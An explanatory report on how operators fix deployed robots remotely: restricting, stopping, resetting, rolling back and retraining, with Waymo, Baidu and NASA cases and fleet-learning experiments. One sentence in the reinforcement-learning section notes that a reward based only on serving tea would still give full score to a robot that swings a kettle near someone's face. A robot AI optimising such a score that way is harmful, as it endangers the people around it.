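# Correcting deployed autonomous robots remotely: how fixes are made, delivered and verified, and the risks of mass updates

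## What can be changed on a deployed robot

Companies that build or operate robotaxis, delivery machines, warehouse robots and humanoids keep changing them after they enter service, sending software, settings and direct commands over a network to add features or correct faults. A change sent this way is an over-the-air update. All the robots that run software from one source form a fleet, and a single robot in it is a unit. A correction begins when someone notices that units are doing something wrong and ends, ideally, with evidence that they have stopped. The difficulty of making a correction depends a good deal on which part of the robot has the fault and who owns the robot.

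A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed one such fault. It hit nearly a third of the city and put out traffic signals on major streets. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases a car first asked a remote worker to confirm its choice. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

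No sensor or motor had failed, and the cars were following Waymo's rules. An engineer working remotely could change the rule that triggers a confirmation request, give the cars better information about the outage, assign more people to answer requests, or take the cars off the street. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they hesitate less at junctions where the signals are dark, and it promised better emergency procedures. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have missed the problem, which arose because so many requests arrived together.

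### From the motors to the remote desk

To classify attacks, *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides a humanoid robot into seven layers: the physical body, sensing and perception, data processing (which includes the fast control loops), middleware, decision-making, application, and the interface with people. Remote repair needs a slightly different division, because some chips are easy to update remotely and others can hardly be updated at all, and because cloud services and remote staff, which the seven layers leave out, can also cause faults.

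Motor-control firmware is the software closest to the hardware. It runs on small chips (microcontrollers) and turns a command, such as a target joint angle, into electric current many times a second. A fault in it can make a joint shake, overshoot or stop short. The chips accept new firmware, but getting it to them is often difficult. In the forum thread *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?* (bricking a device means leaving it unable to start), a robot operator, hadiaali, described a small fleet of mobile robots whose main computers took updates over the air, while every change to the motor and safety chips needed somebody to plug in a cable. This was an annoyance with three robots and would take a full day with thirty. Others replied that a robot's main computer can load the firmware onto the chip itself, provided the chip keeps its old firmware in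 a second slot. Two people in the thread were building their own update tools, so they had an interest in the answer, but the thread does suggest that the cable is needed more because remote updating hasn't been built for these chips than because the chips can't support it.

The operating system, usually Linux, runs above the firmware, together with drivers for the sensors and the middleware that passes messages between programs. Faults at this level include programs that crash or hang, drivers that don't match a new camera, and messages that arrive late. Engineers have maintained remote Linux machines for decades and can use the same tools on robots. Intel's *OTA Updates*, a guide for mobile robots, gives the steps for updating the operating system and firmware from a remote console, after which the robot's computer reboots. A reboot is much more serious in a moving vehicle than in a data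 centre, and *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) notes that vehicles cannot take critical updates while they are moving or carrying passengers.

Maps and settings can also be changed, sometimes very quickly. A setting is a value that the code looks up while it runs, such as a top speed, a boundary, or the heaviest rain in which the robot may work. These values define much of the operational design domain (ODD), the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a robot may operate by itself. Typical faults are a map with a lane that no longer exists, or a limit that lets the robot into conditions it cannot handle. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration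 (NHTSA), the company applied new weather restrictions and map changes to all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day, while the final fix was still in development. Calibrations, the numbers that describe how each camera or laser scanner is mounted on the robot, resemble settings but are harder to correct. Bhattacharjee and Shi note that a vehicle has to go to a depot if a sensor needs recalibrating.

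The policy is the part of the software that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. In many newer robots it is a neural network, which typically fails by producing the wrong action in situations that its training covered badly. For example, a gripper may crush soft packages. An operator can replace the whole network remotely, as a file, but producing a better network is harder than delivering it.

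Many robots also have a separate safety controller, a simple processor that monitors speed, distance or an emergency-stop button and cuts power to the motors regardless of what the policy commands. Its faults tend to be wrong limits, such as a protective distance that is too short for the robot's real stopping distance, or so long that the robot halts for every passer-by. Engineers could often change these limits remotely, but there is good reason to make that difficult, because the controller protects people only if a bad update to the rest of the robot cannot disable it. In hadiaali's fleet, the same kind of small chip handled both motor control and safety, and people in the thread advised taking a robot out of service before reprogramming either.

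Off the robot, cloud services assign jobs, plan routes, distribute maps and record the state of each unit. A fault there might send a delivery robot to a closed street or break robots whose own software has not changed. For example, Bhattacharjee and Shi warn that when a map service changes its data format, the vehicles may need a matching update at the same moment. Because no robot has to install anything, repairs to a cloud service are easy to deliver and take effect at once for every unit that depends on it.

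An operator can also change the staffing, training and instructions of its remote assistance team without modifying the robots. Staff may answer slowly or wrongly, or follow a procedure that does not fit the event. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that pictures of the San Francisco outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a blockage can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if both the software and the assistance staff handle each car in isolation. Giving staff a new way to command a car remotely also requires matching software on the car.

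### Code, settings and weights

One download can contain code, settings and weights, but each is corrected differently. People write code, so an engineer can usually find the lines behind a wrong action, change them, and reason about what else will change. Settings are easier to correct because the code that uses them stays the same. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Training sets them, and nobody chose any one of them for a particular purpose, so an engineer can't look up what it is for.

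Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a neural network for whole-body movement. The network has 10 million parameters and runs a thousand times a second, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. If the robot leaned too far when carrying a load, engineers could have looked for the line responsible in the old code. With the network, they have to gather or simulate more examples, train it again, and then recheck walking, turning and everything else, since the same weights produce all of it. The advantage is that the network produces behaviour nobody had managed to write by hand. An earlier version received no information about the ground ahead, so stairs and ramps required hand-tuned modes and an operator's help. Figure later announced a version that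 takes in the surroundings. Outsiders can't judge whether the network fails less often than the code it replaced, because Figure gave no error rates with its demonstration, as The Decoder noted.

Changing a network's weights, the code that runs before and after it, or the calibrations alone is risky. For example, a network needs images scaled in a particular way, and ordinary code does the scaling. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore recommend shipping all three as one signed package. They also describe how a new pedestrian classifier could alter the timing of messages to the planner, the module that chooses the car's path, and so change the path even if no one edited the planner.

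### Finding the layer at fault

A robot's symptoms are a poor guide to which layer of its software needs fixing. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) classified 885 bugs from 80 open-source projects for AI-driven robots by symptom and cause. In 104 cases, the AI component gave unreliable output. Ordinary programming errors, such as a variable with the wrong value or a misused library call, caused 79 of these. The other 25 had causes specific to AI-driven robots, mostly problems with the model or its training data. Ordinary errors also caused 87 of the 89 cases of unexpected movement, such as a jittering arm. Retraining the network would therefore not have fixed most of the bugs behind these two symptoms.

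Those proportions probably don't hold for commercial fleets. The bugs come from public code repositories, where developers log what they can reproduce, and they may never file a bug report for a policy that merely performs badly in some kitchens.

Errors also pass from one layer to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because the perception software misclassified the situation and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. An engineer could improve the perception software, or make the planner keep the car still after any impact that the perception software cannot classify with confidence. The second fix would also work for some perception errors that nobody has seen yet.

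### The possible corrections

An operator can restrict what its robots may do, which leaves the fault in place. A reset clears a robot's temporary state and restarts it on the same software. A rollback returns the robot to an earlier version. A patch changes the code or settings that produced the fault. Retraining produces new model weights from new or rebalanced data. In unlearning, researchers try to remove a single behaviour from a trained model while keeping the rest.

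The right correction depends on the fault. A reset may free a program that has hung, but it can't correct a wrong map. A rollback helps only if an earlier version lacked the fault, which may not have been true of Waymo's confirmation requests in San Francisco, since they dated from its early deployment. Operators often combine several measures. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, changed its operating procedures and expanded what remote assistance could do, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But by November 2026 the company had halted freeway driving again, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

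### Who owns the robots

Waymo told NHTSA that it owned all the vehicles in the flood recall and had information about the software on each one, so it had no owners or dealers to notify. An operator that owns its whole fleet can park its vehicles, call them to a depot for recalibration, and keep any that missed an update off the road. An update still takes time to reach every vehicle because they become free at different hours. Waymo took from 16 to 29 June 2026 to install the construction-zone software on its driverless vehicles.

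A manufacturer has less control over robots it has sold. Ubiquity Robotics' *Firmware Upgrade* advises customers to upgrade the motor controller only if they run into a problem that the company knows it has fixed. The customer must then connect the robot to the internet or copy the file onto it. UFACTORY's *How to update the joint firmware?* has users of the company's robot arms connect a tool to the arm and choose the right file for their model from three lines of firmware. Upgrading only to fix a known problem is reasonable advice for machines that work, but it almost guarantees that robots in the field will run different versions.

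Some deployed robots will be offline, behind a customer's firewall or in a storeroom with a flat battery. Some owners will decline the update, perhaps because their production line depends on the robot's current behaviour. The manufacturer then cannot install the fix, and may be unable to take the robot out of service either. Figure says it can send new behaviours and upgrades to its entire fleet simultaneously, but this can work only for robots that are switched on and connected, and whose owners allow the update. Most of the public evidence on remote correction comes from robotaxis, whose operators control the vehicles. Robots in other people's homes and factories will probably be harder to correct.

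### Installed and corrected

After any of these changes, whoever is responsible for the fleet needs to check whether each unit runs the intended software and whether it now behaves correctly. They can check each unit's software from records, and Bhattacharjee and Shi want operators to be able to audit at any time which version runs on which vehicle. Checking behaviour takes tests and experience in the field, because a unit can run the intended version and still do the wrong thing.

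Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. The company had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 to stop them passing buses with flashing red lights, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. But most of the violations came later, the regulator said in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. A check of software versions that month should have passed every recalled car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. How strongly that suggests the problem is fixed depends on how many stopped school buses its cars met in the following months, some of which fell in the summer holidays.

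## Restricting, stopping, resetting and rolling back

When an operator discovers a fault, its robots are usually already at work and no corrected software exists yet. Engineers can take months to write and test a fix. In the meantime, the operator can restrict the conditions in which the robots work, stop them, restart them, or restore an earlier version of the software. These measures are faster than a repair, but they can fail in their own ways.

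### Narrowing the operating conditions

A restriction keeps a robot away from situations it handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop for a flooded road, which led to recall 26E026. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes an accident in San Antonio in which floodwater swept a car into a creek, apparently the same car. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the car had detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The fault therefore lay in the decision to continue, not in the sensors.

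Waymo's first response did not change that decision. The weather and map limits it applied that day only kept its cars from driving at times and in places where a fast road was likely to flood. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later.

A weather restriction has to take effect before streets flood, which did not happen in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that a storm flooded streets before any flash flood advisory had gone out, and that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo car that got stuck in a flooded church car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and finally took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice, and after two and a half hours she finished her commute, which normally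 takes 20 minutes, in another company's car. The newspaper also asked how a Waymo car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, which a restriction triggered by rain would not cover. Waymo did not answer.

Waymo then fell back on a much cruder restriction, suspending service across whole regions. By 21 May it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been closed since late April. It suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, when streets were already under water. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one of its cars had blocked a flooded junction that day and another sat disabled on a flooded boulevard. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo closed at 4 a.m. the following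 Monday, before the next storms arrived. Closing a whole region means the company doesn't have to predict which streets will flood, but it also prevents every trip that would have gone well.

It is unclear whether a permanent fix followed. On 11 May NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which listed the remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to describe one in an amended report. No amended report or final remedy appears to have become public by late November 2026, though one may exist. The Los Angeles Times looked back on the recall that month and mentioned only the weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards. The cars that stalled in November don't settle the question, because the recall concerned faster roads and the news reports don't explain how those cars came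 to be in the water. A few months without incidents wouldn't settle it either, because a fleet kept off the roads when it rains will have few flood incidents whatever its software would do in a flood.

Regulators can impose restrictions too. California's new rules allow its Department of Motor Vehicles to limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

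### Stopping the fleet

Stopping a robot changes only its motion. A stopped car still has the fault, still has passengers inside, and still takes up space on the road.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they cannot determine what to do. This rule is sensible for a single car, but many cars followed it at once during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the same count of stoppages, which could include several by one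 car.

At least 63 cars stayed where they were until someone came to retrieve them. According to SFCTA, at least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers to the fire service. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported.

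The cars had halted in the road without being ordered to. When Waymo did give an order, it told them to pull over and park, which clears the lane if the car can still move. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems right in that the cars did what Waymo had programmed them to do, although the program relied on somebody promptly answering their requests for help. Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can now message the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars pass dark signals without asking for help. The company would not tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per car or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders can't judge how the fleet would cope with a different event in which many cars need help at once.

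Stopping a car on a fast road can endanger the people inside. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* noted that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to get out, and that local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

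Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Users could book cars again in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), but the company had still not published a cause. An unnamed industry source quoted in the article thought that a safety self-check had stopped the cars as a precaution. If so, Baidu needs to change where its cars stop after a failed check. If the cars had instead lost the ability to drive, Baidu needs to find the fault that disabled them.

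A stop command for any robot has to specify how the machine should stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting the power at once (category 0), bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power (category 1), and halting it with the power left on (category 2). Cutting the power at once would make a humanoid that has to balance fall over, and a gripper that needs power to hold on would drop its load. California now lets local emergency officials declare an area off limits to robotaxis, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV. The time limit applies to sending the order, and a car already stuck in the area still needs somebody to move it.

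### Resetting

A reset clears the robot's working memory, which holds queued messages, half-finished tasks, the robot's estimate of its position and its record of what was just nearby. The installed software, weights, saved maps, settings and stored files survive because the robot reads them back from permanent storage as it starts. A reset usually takes seconds or minutes.

A reset can fix a program that has slowly used up its memory, but not a problem caused by something in the street. If Waymo had restarted a car at a dark traffic signal in San Francisco, the car would have faced the same signal with the same rules, and might well have asked for confirmation again. A reset can also be dangerous because it erases the car's working memory. A car that restarts just after a collision loses its record of a pedestrian who fell in front of it, and its cameras may not show the ground beneath the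 bumper.

Space missions provide some of the best-documented resets, since engineers can usually work on a spacecraft only remotely. NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander began resetting itself within days of landing in July 1997. Its computer ran tasks of different priority. A low-priority task that gathered weather data sometimes locked a resource that a high-priority task, which distributed data around the lander, also needed. The weather task normally released the lock almost at once, but medium-priority tasks could interrupt it, and the high-priority task then had to wait for all of them. Programmers call this fault priority inversion. Another task regularly checked whether the data distribution had finished, and the computer reset if it hadn't.

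Each reset got the lander working again. Data already collected survived, according to Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day. The flaw remained, so the lander reset again whenever the timing was unlucky. The team reproduced the fault on a replica on Earth and found that an option called priority inheritance was switched off for the lock in question. With the option on, a task that holds the lock temporarily takes on the priority of the task waiting for it, so medium-priority work can't interrupt it. The engineers uploaded a small patch that switched the option on, which fixed the fault.

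Spirit, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in January 2004, began restarting repeatedly and stopped sending useful data less than three weeks after landing. Its flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, had filled up with files, many left over from the flight to Mars. Each time the rover started, its software tried to load the directory of these files into working memory, ran out of room and reset. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, reported more than 60 restarts in three days. The rover also stayed on at night when it should have powered down, which drained its batteries.

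Engineers broke the loop by commanding the rover to start without reading its flash memory. They could then delete files, and in February they reformatted the memory. Recovery depended on a stripped-down startup mode that did not need the damaged data, and on a radio link that still worked while the main software was failing. A delivery robot in a similar loop would need a visit from a technician if it lacked either one.

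### Rolling back

If a unit has kept its earlier software, for example in a second storage slot, a rollback takes little longer than a restart. Otherwise the unit has to download the old version. A rollback is the obvious response when an update breaks something that used to work (a regression), because the operator already has experience with the older version.

Rolling back to an earlier software version would probably not have stopped Waymo's vehicles from driving into floodwater. The recall covers driving systems produced between March 2022 and 20 April 2026, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect.

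A rollback also removes the newer version's fixes. The software that Waymo installed for its construction-zone recall in June 2026 also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in such zones, according to the company's report to NHTSA. If that release had caused a new problem, removing it would have undone both improvements. Engineers can often undo one change in ordinary code and keep the rest, but they can't do this with a retrained neural network, because its old and new behaviour come from the same weights. Reinstalling the previous weights brings back every mistake that the retraining corrected. Old software may also contain security holes that attackers have since learned about, so some devices block the installation of earlier versions.

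Rolling back a robot's software does not roll back its data. Suppose an update introduces a new way of marking closed lanes on the map, and the robots then download maps in the new format. After a rollback, the older software may fail to load these maps. Or it may load them but skip the entries it doesn't recognise, which is worse, because the robot will seem to be working normally as it drives into a closed lane. Cloud services can cause the same problem if they have already switched to messages that only the newer version can read.

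The operator could also roll back the maps, but they may contain corrections too. Waymo had put part of its flood restriction into its maps, so restoring the 19 April maps would have undone part of the recall's interim remedy. Before relying on a rollback, an operator should try it on a unit that has already run the new version and still holds the data that version saved, because this kind of clash would not show up on a freshly wiped robot.

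A remote rollback also needs a working link to the robot, unless the robot can revert by itself. In November 1982, controllers sent new battery-charging software to NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars since 1976, to get more out of its ageing batteries. The upload overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Restoring the old data would probably have fixed the problem, but the controllers had lost the link they needed to send it. They tried to make contact for about four months, using their best guess of where the antenna was pointing, but never heard from the lander again.

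## Retraining a fleet from its own failures

When neither a reset nor a rollback can correct a robot's neural network, engineers have to change its weights. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the existing network further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Many of these examples can come from the fleet's own failures, because each one happened in a situation that the earlier training covered badly.

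Two papers describe this process in detail. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots on five tabletop tasks. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AgiBot G1 robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. Most of its authors work for AgiBot. Both papers fine-tuned vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements.

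### From a failed attempt to new weights

In one task in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot places a manual, cable, charger, case and phone in a box and closes it, which takes two to three minutes. The policy had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections, and succeeded in 79.2% of attempts.

The retraining loop begins with each robot logging its camera images, joint positions and actions. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure, then resets the table. On a commercial fleet, noticing the failure may be the hardest step, because nobody watches every robot. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus may log the trip as ordinary, because the software that made the error is also responsible for flagging it.

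The training system then searches successful attempts from the whole fleet for similar movements. The operator's mark doesn't show when the attempt went wrong, so the system takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the attempt did. It compares the images and joint positions in this clip with those from the successful attempts, and a movement can match even if it took up to twice as long. The system picks the ten closest matches, adds a second before and after each, and trains the policy on them more often. The policy copies only actions from successful attempts, but the failures determine which of those actions it is trained on most.

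In a comparison with 16 robots, the policy started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% after retraining with this search. Retraining on all the fleet's successes equally, without the search, lowered it to 64.2%.

The search probably works less well when the cause of a failure occurred much earlier. If a robot inserts the manual crookedly and can't close the lid two minutes later, the last three seconds show only a problem with the lid. The paper's proof that the search helps assumes that the stages of a task are independent, which rules out this case.

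The method also works only if some robot has already succeeded in a similar situation. If none has, engineers can simulate the situation, or people can steer the robot to show it the right action. Simulation is cheaper for rare or dangerous events. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators, warns that realistic images can hide wrong physics and that a policy can keep the biases of the simulator it trained in. For example, a robot that practises on simulated floodwater may learn how the simulator's water behaves, even where real water behaves differently.

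A central computer then fine-tunes the policy. For imitation, training lowers a loss such as

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, g_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and each of the N examples consists of sensor readings $o_i$, an instruction $g_i$ and an action $a_i$ to copy. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, g_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to do what the examples show. (VLA models that output continuous movements often use a squared error instead, but the principle is the same.)

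Finally, the operator sends the new weights to the fleet. In an eight-hour run by Wang, Li and colleagues, a recording typically became available for training 41 seconds after the attempt, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after its release. The system released a new policy every 50 training steps, which is probably too often for anyone to test each version. A commercial operator would need to slow delivery to test for regressions, and perhaps to run the new policy alongside the old one while the old one still controls the robot.

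Collecting the data is also harder outside a laboratory. Each robot in the phone-packing task produced 1.58 GB about every four minutes, or roughly 50 megabits per second. Many home internet connections can't upload that fast, so household robots would probably have to send only selected clips.

With 96 robots, success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across all five tasks, using the largest fleet for each, the average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other units of the same model. But each test had only 120 attempts, and the two failures at phone packing are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, which would be far too high for a task in which a failure could injure someone.

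Small fleets did much worse. With eight robots, the policy performed worse after retraining than before it on phone packing and stool assembly. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the variety of robots or the quantity of data made the difference.

### Corrections, rewards and learning on one robot

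The most direct way to retrain a policy is to have it imitate human corrections. In human-gated dataset aggregation (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the policy learns to copy what the person did. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, HG-DAgger raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%, before the robots began learning from their own attempts. Each correction is informative because it shows the right action at the moment the robot needed it. Engineers can also inspect the actions the policy will copy, which gives them considerable control over the result.

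Learning from human corrections requires somebody to be ready to take over. As the fleets in that experiment grew, the benefit of corrections levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third, possibly because people could not supervise so many robots closely. People also correct the same mistake in different ways, which can give the policy inconsistent examples.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. Wang, Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate how promising each movement was, so that a reward at the end of a five-minute task could influence choices made near the beginning. Training then shifted the policy towards

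$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/c}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's rating of movement a in situation s. Movements with a high rating become more likely, but a movement that the old policy almost never made stays unlikely unless its rating is much higher. The constant c determines how far the policy may depart from its old behaviour.

The scores below are averages out of 1, with partial credit for completing some of the steps in the long tasks.

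| Training method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks | Brewing tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning on older recordings | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The same, followed by training on the fleet | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Training on the fleet took four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, and accounts for the rise from 0.88 to 0.95. The earlier improvement came from 652.5 hours of older recordings, about a third of them failures. Imitation learning could use only the 336.6 hours of successful demonstrations and its own 60 robot-hours of new data. The two methods therefore learned from different data, although being able to learn from failures is a real advantage of reinforcement learning.

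Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also tested RECAP, a method that collects a batch of attempts and trains on them using a critic. After one round, the policy packed phones successfully in 75.0% of attempts, slightly below its starting rate.

Engineers also have less control over the behavior reinforcement learning produces, because they specify a score and training finds the actions. If the score depends only on whether the tea gets served, a robot that swings a kettle past someone's face can still get the maximum score. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

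A single robot can also learn from its own attempts without waiting for the fleet, and it can adapt to its own worn joints and its owner's kitchen. But it would need four days to collect as much data as 96 robots collect in an hour. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a method called RLT used rewards and human corrections from one robot to train an add-on that adjusted the VLA model's movements without changing the model's weights. RLT averaged 85.0%, compared with 97.3% for the fleet method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLT, because the tests ran only on robots other than the one that had learned the policy.

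Letting each robot learn separately gives a manufacturer the least control over its fleet. After a few months, a thousand robots would have a thousand different policies, and testing one would reveal little about the others.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on new examples can destroy its older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights produce many skills, and the fine-tuning loss measures performance only on the new examples.

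Suppose a simple policy calculates grip force, in newtons, as $w_1 \times \text{mass} + w_2 \times \text{softness}$. Mass is in kilograms, and softness is 1 for a soft package and 0 for a hard one. The weights start at $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0$. A hard 2 kg box gets 20 N, which is right. A soft 1 kg package needs 6 N but gets 10 N, which crushes it.

Engineers now fine-tune the policy on the soft package alone, with the squared error $(w_1 + w_2 - 6)^2$ as the loss. Both weights affect this loss equally, so training lowers each by 2. The soft package gets the right force, but the hard box gets only 16 N and slips.

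One remedy is to add a penalty that holds the weights near their old values:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_j$ is the importance of weight j to the old skills. If both weights count equally ($F_1 = F_2 = 1$) and λ is 2, neither object gets the right force after training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates each weight's importance from the old task. The force on the hard box depends only on $w_1$, so EWC would protect that weight and leave $w_2$ free to change.

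| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Soft 1 kg package (needs 6 N) | Hard 2 kg box (needs 20 N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 10 N | 20 N |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8 | −2 | 6 N | 16 N |
| Equal penalty | 9 | −1 | 8 N | 18 N |
| Penalty weighted by importance | 10 | −4 | 6 N | 20 N |

Real VLA models have billions of weights, many of which matter to several skills at once, so a solution this clean is rarely available.

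Researchers disagree about how badly VLA models forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained models keep most of their skills, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues object that such tests use simulated tasks that resemble each other and may have appeared in the models' original training.

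Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a VLA model on five tasks in turn, using a real robot arm. The final model averaged 31.4 out of 100. It scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second, whereas models trained only for those tasks had scored 100 and 97.5. This is strong evidence that plain fine-tuning on demonstrations can severely damage skills a model learned earlier. It doesn't refute *Simple Recipe Works*, because Zhu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

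Their results also support a simple remedy, experience replay, which mixes old demonstrations into the new training. It raised the average to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations prevented almost all forgetting, as long as training used them often. When only one training batch in twenty came from the old demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks still fell by 21 points on average.

*Actions as Language* (2025) notes that another common remedy, mixing robot data with general images and text, takes many training runs and robot tests to tune. While training on the fleet, Wang, Li and colleagues also froze the part of the model that interprets images and instructions, and updated only the part that produces movements.

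### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

Penalties and replay make forgetting less likely, but engineers still have to test the updated network to see whether it kept a particular skill. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to guarantee a chosen property before the update begins. The method computes a region of weights where the property always holds, then keeps the training inside it.

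In the gripper example, suppose the hard box is safe with any force from 18 to 22 N. Its force is $2w_1$, so the box is safe when $w_1$ is between 9 and 11, whatever the value of $w_2$. Fine-tuning on the soft package lowers both weights until $w_1$ reaches 9. After that, the program resets $w_1$ to 9 whenever a training step would take it lower, while $w_2$ continues down to −3. The soft package then gets exactly 6 N and the hard box gets 18 N.

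Finding the region is much harder for a neural network. The researchers give every weight its own interval and use interval bound propagation. For a given input, this method calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron in the first layer could take with weights anywhere in their intervals. It passes these ranges to the next layer and continues until it has a range for the output. It then uses the output ranges for many test examples to derive an upper limit on the network's error. This limit is never too low, but it may be much too high because the method can combine extreme values that could not occur together.

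The program then looks for the largest region R whose error limit B(R) stays below an allowed error δ. It searches for a solution to

$$\max_{R}\;\min_{\mu \ge 0}\;\Big[\text{size}(R) + \mu\,\big(\delta - B(R)\big)\Big]$$

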